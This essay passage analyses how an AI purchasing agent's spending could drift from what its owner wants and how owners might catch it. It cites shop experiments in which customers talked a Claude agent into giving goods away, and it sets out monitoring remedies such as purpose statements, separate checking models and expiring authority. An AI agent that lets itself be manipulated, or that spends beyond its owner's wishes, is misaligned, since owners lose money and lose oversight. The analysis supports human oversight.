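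We can't tell from that how soon an ordinary owner would notice. The people in charge set up the shop to see what an AI would do with it, so they had reason to study the AI's mistakes. Some of the customers exploiting it were their colleagues. Selling cubes below cost is also a mistake someone can recognize from one sale, unlike a slow change in otherwise ordinary purchases.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and tools made the shop profitable in its second phase, though people could still manipulate it.

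*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a more gradual decline in an office vending business that a Claude agent ran for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and hand out goods. It eventually set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases, including a live fish, and went broke. The decline may have been hard to see in any one conversation, but an owner reading a list of purchases would probably have noticed the fish.

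### How well the comparison holds

An agent's purchases share several features with the cases in which people missed slow change. An agent can make many purchases that each seem too small to be worth the owner's time. The owner often sees a monthly summary instead of each purchase, much as a shuttle manager might see one page of an 18-page analysis. If the summary compares spending with the previous month's, every rise looks small.

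Drift can also occur in decisions that the owner leaves to the agent and doesn't see. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it. If buying works the same way, an owner might decide that the firm needs market data and leave the agent to choose the supplier, the price plan and the renewal terms.

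But unlike many of the fishers, a firm can keep every receipt. Software can compare today's purchases with the first month's as easily as with last month's. If an owner's problem is failing to notice a change in spending, the records already contain the information they need to correct it.

The owner also bears the loss, unlike the people who were paid a share of the amount for approving estimates of the pennies in a jar. But the incentive to check is weak at first. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to go through a month's purchases and the owner values their time at $30 an hour. The check then costs $10, so it isn't worth doing to catch $4 of waste that month. But the owner will be making a mistake if they keep skipping it for that reason as the waste grows.

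Records don't help much when the standard itself changes, since NASA measured the burnt seals and kept flying. On balance, the earlier cases are a good guide to what could happen when nobody compares old purchases with new ones, but they give little reason to think that owners can't make the comparison.

### A bill that never changes

The growing bill in the first section would eventually exceed a fixed limit. The owner has less evidence of drift when the bill stays the same. Suppose an agent spends exactly $200 a month, at first all on recurring purchases the owner wants. Each month it replaces $4 of these with recurring purchases the owner doesn't want, so the unwanted share grows by 2 percentage points a month.

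| Month | Total bill | Unwanted this month | Unwanted since the start | Newly unwanted since last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200 | $20 | $60 | $4 |
| 10 | $200 | $40 | $220 | $4 |
| 15 | $200 | $60 | $480 | $4 |
| 20 | $200 | $80 | $840 | $4 |

In month *n*, the unwanted items cost 4*n* dollars, bringing the total to 2*n*(*n* + 1) dollars. In month 20, they cost $80, and the total reaches $840.

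An owner can't detect this by any check on the total. The bill matches last month's, the twelve-month average and the original $200, and the deviations from $200 add up to zero. If the limit was $250, a yes-or-no record of months over budget would list every month as under.

An itemised list isn't enough if it compares each month only with the one before. It would show $4 of new items in month 20, just as it did in month 1. A comparison with the first month's list would show $20 of unwanted items in month 5. An owner who reacts when a tenth of the bill has changed would catch the drift then, after losing a total of $60.

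The owner might also find out through a shortage, because wanted purchases have fallen from $200 to $120. If the agent has stopped buying printer ink, someone will soon complain. The drift is harder to notice if the agent drops things that nobody misses quickly, or if the firm needs less than it used to and the agent spends the difference on unwanted purchases.

### Remedies that fit an agent

A fixed list of past purchases can show that the agent's spending has changed, but not whether the owner wanted the change. To judge that, the owner needs a written statement of what the agent is for. "Buy what the firm needs" is too vague to compare with a receipt. A more useful statement would be "Buy the weekly price data, one design program and printer supplies, and ask me before adding anything that renews."

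The statement should be stored outside the agent's memory, so that compression can't erase it and the agent can't revise it. The owner should record the reason for every change to it, as with a spending limit. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes a similar record for a firm's purchasing agent. The record would keep the human reviewers' decisions alongside the agent's negotiations, so that someone could check them later.

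That design also sends unusually large commitments, such as a multi-year exclusive contract, to a person for approval while routine orders go ahead. This would catch one bad contract but not twenty small purchases that are each below the threshold, so the owner still needs to compare the whole list with the statement from time to time.

How often to check depends on what each check costs. The table below continues the constant-total example over 20 months. It assumes that each check takes $10 worth of the owner's time and that the owner immediately cancels every unwanted item.

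| How often the owner checks | Cost of unwanted items | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | $80 | $200 | $280 |
| Every 3 months | $156 | $60 | $216 |
| Every 6 months | $264 | $30 | $294 |
| Every 12 months | $456 | $10 | $466 |
| Never | $840 | $0 | $840 |

Checking every three months is cheapest here. Other assumptions would give a different interval, but even an owner with perfect attention isn't always best off checking every purchase. Real owners' attention fades, which is another reason to ask for it less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Users may look harder at plans or just have more opinions about them, but either way they don't approve plans automatically.

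Software could make the comparison for the owner and show only the items that don't fit. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a checking model should see the statement and the receipts but not the agent's history, in case it picks up the agent's habits. That precaution is untested for purchases. The owner would also have to review the software's work occasionally, or risk becoming complacent like the people who used the flight-simulator aid.

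When an owner looks at an item, what they see alongside it matters. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites focused on the path it had chosen and became less aware of the rest of the page. Thirteen of them said they had to guess the reasons for its choices. An explanation beside each purchase would help with the guessing, but it could also keep the owner's attention on what the agent chose. Owners may do better to compare the purchase with the statement first and read the explanation afterwards.

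The last remedy is to let the agent's authority expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues that control depends on what the user first allowed and on whether that authorization runs out or comes up for review when circumstances change. An owner could permit each recurring purchase for three months at a time. In the constant-total example, unwanted items would then cost at most $12 a month unless the owner renewed them, because each $4 addition would end after its third payment.

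Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item when the price falls to a level the customer has set, according to ConsumerAffairs, and the order stands unless the customer cancels within 24 hours. Expiring authority has the opposite default, since a purchase ends unless the owner renews it. Like any forced renewal, this can cut off something the firm needs. It suits optional subscriptions better than services such as the firm's website hosting, which the owner would do better to review without a threat of disconnection.

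### Many small drifts at once

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence over their societies gradually, without any AI system seizing power. They reason that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over more of both. Each handover may look sensible on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also counts societal disempowerment among the harms that may appear gradually. Agents' purchases could contribute in a small way. An agent that slightly favours certain sellers costs its owner little, but millions of agents built on the same model could shift a whole market towards those sellers. One objection is that small drifts add up only if they lean the same way, and many may cancel out. Owners who lose money can also change their instructions or switch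 to another agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers, too, can choose how much autonomy to build in as agents become more capable. Competition for owners' money would discourage harmful drift only to the extent that owners can tell they are losing money.
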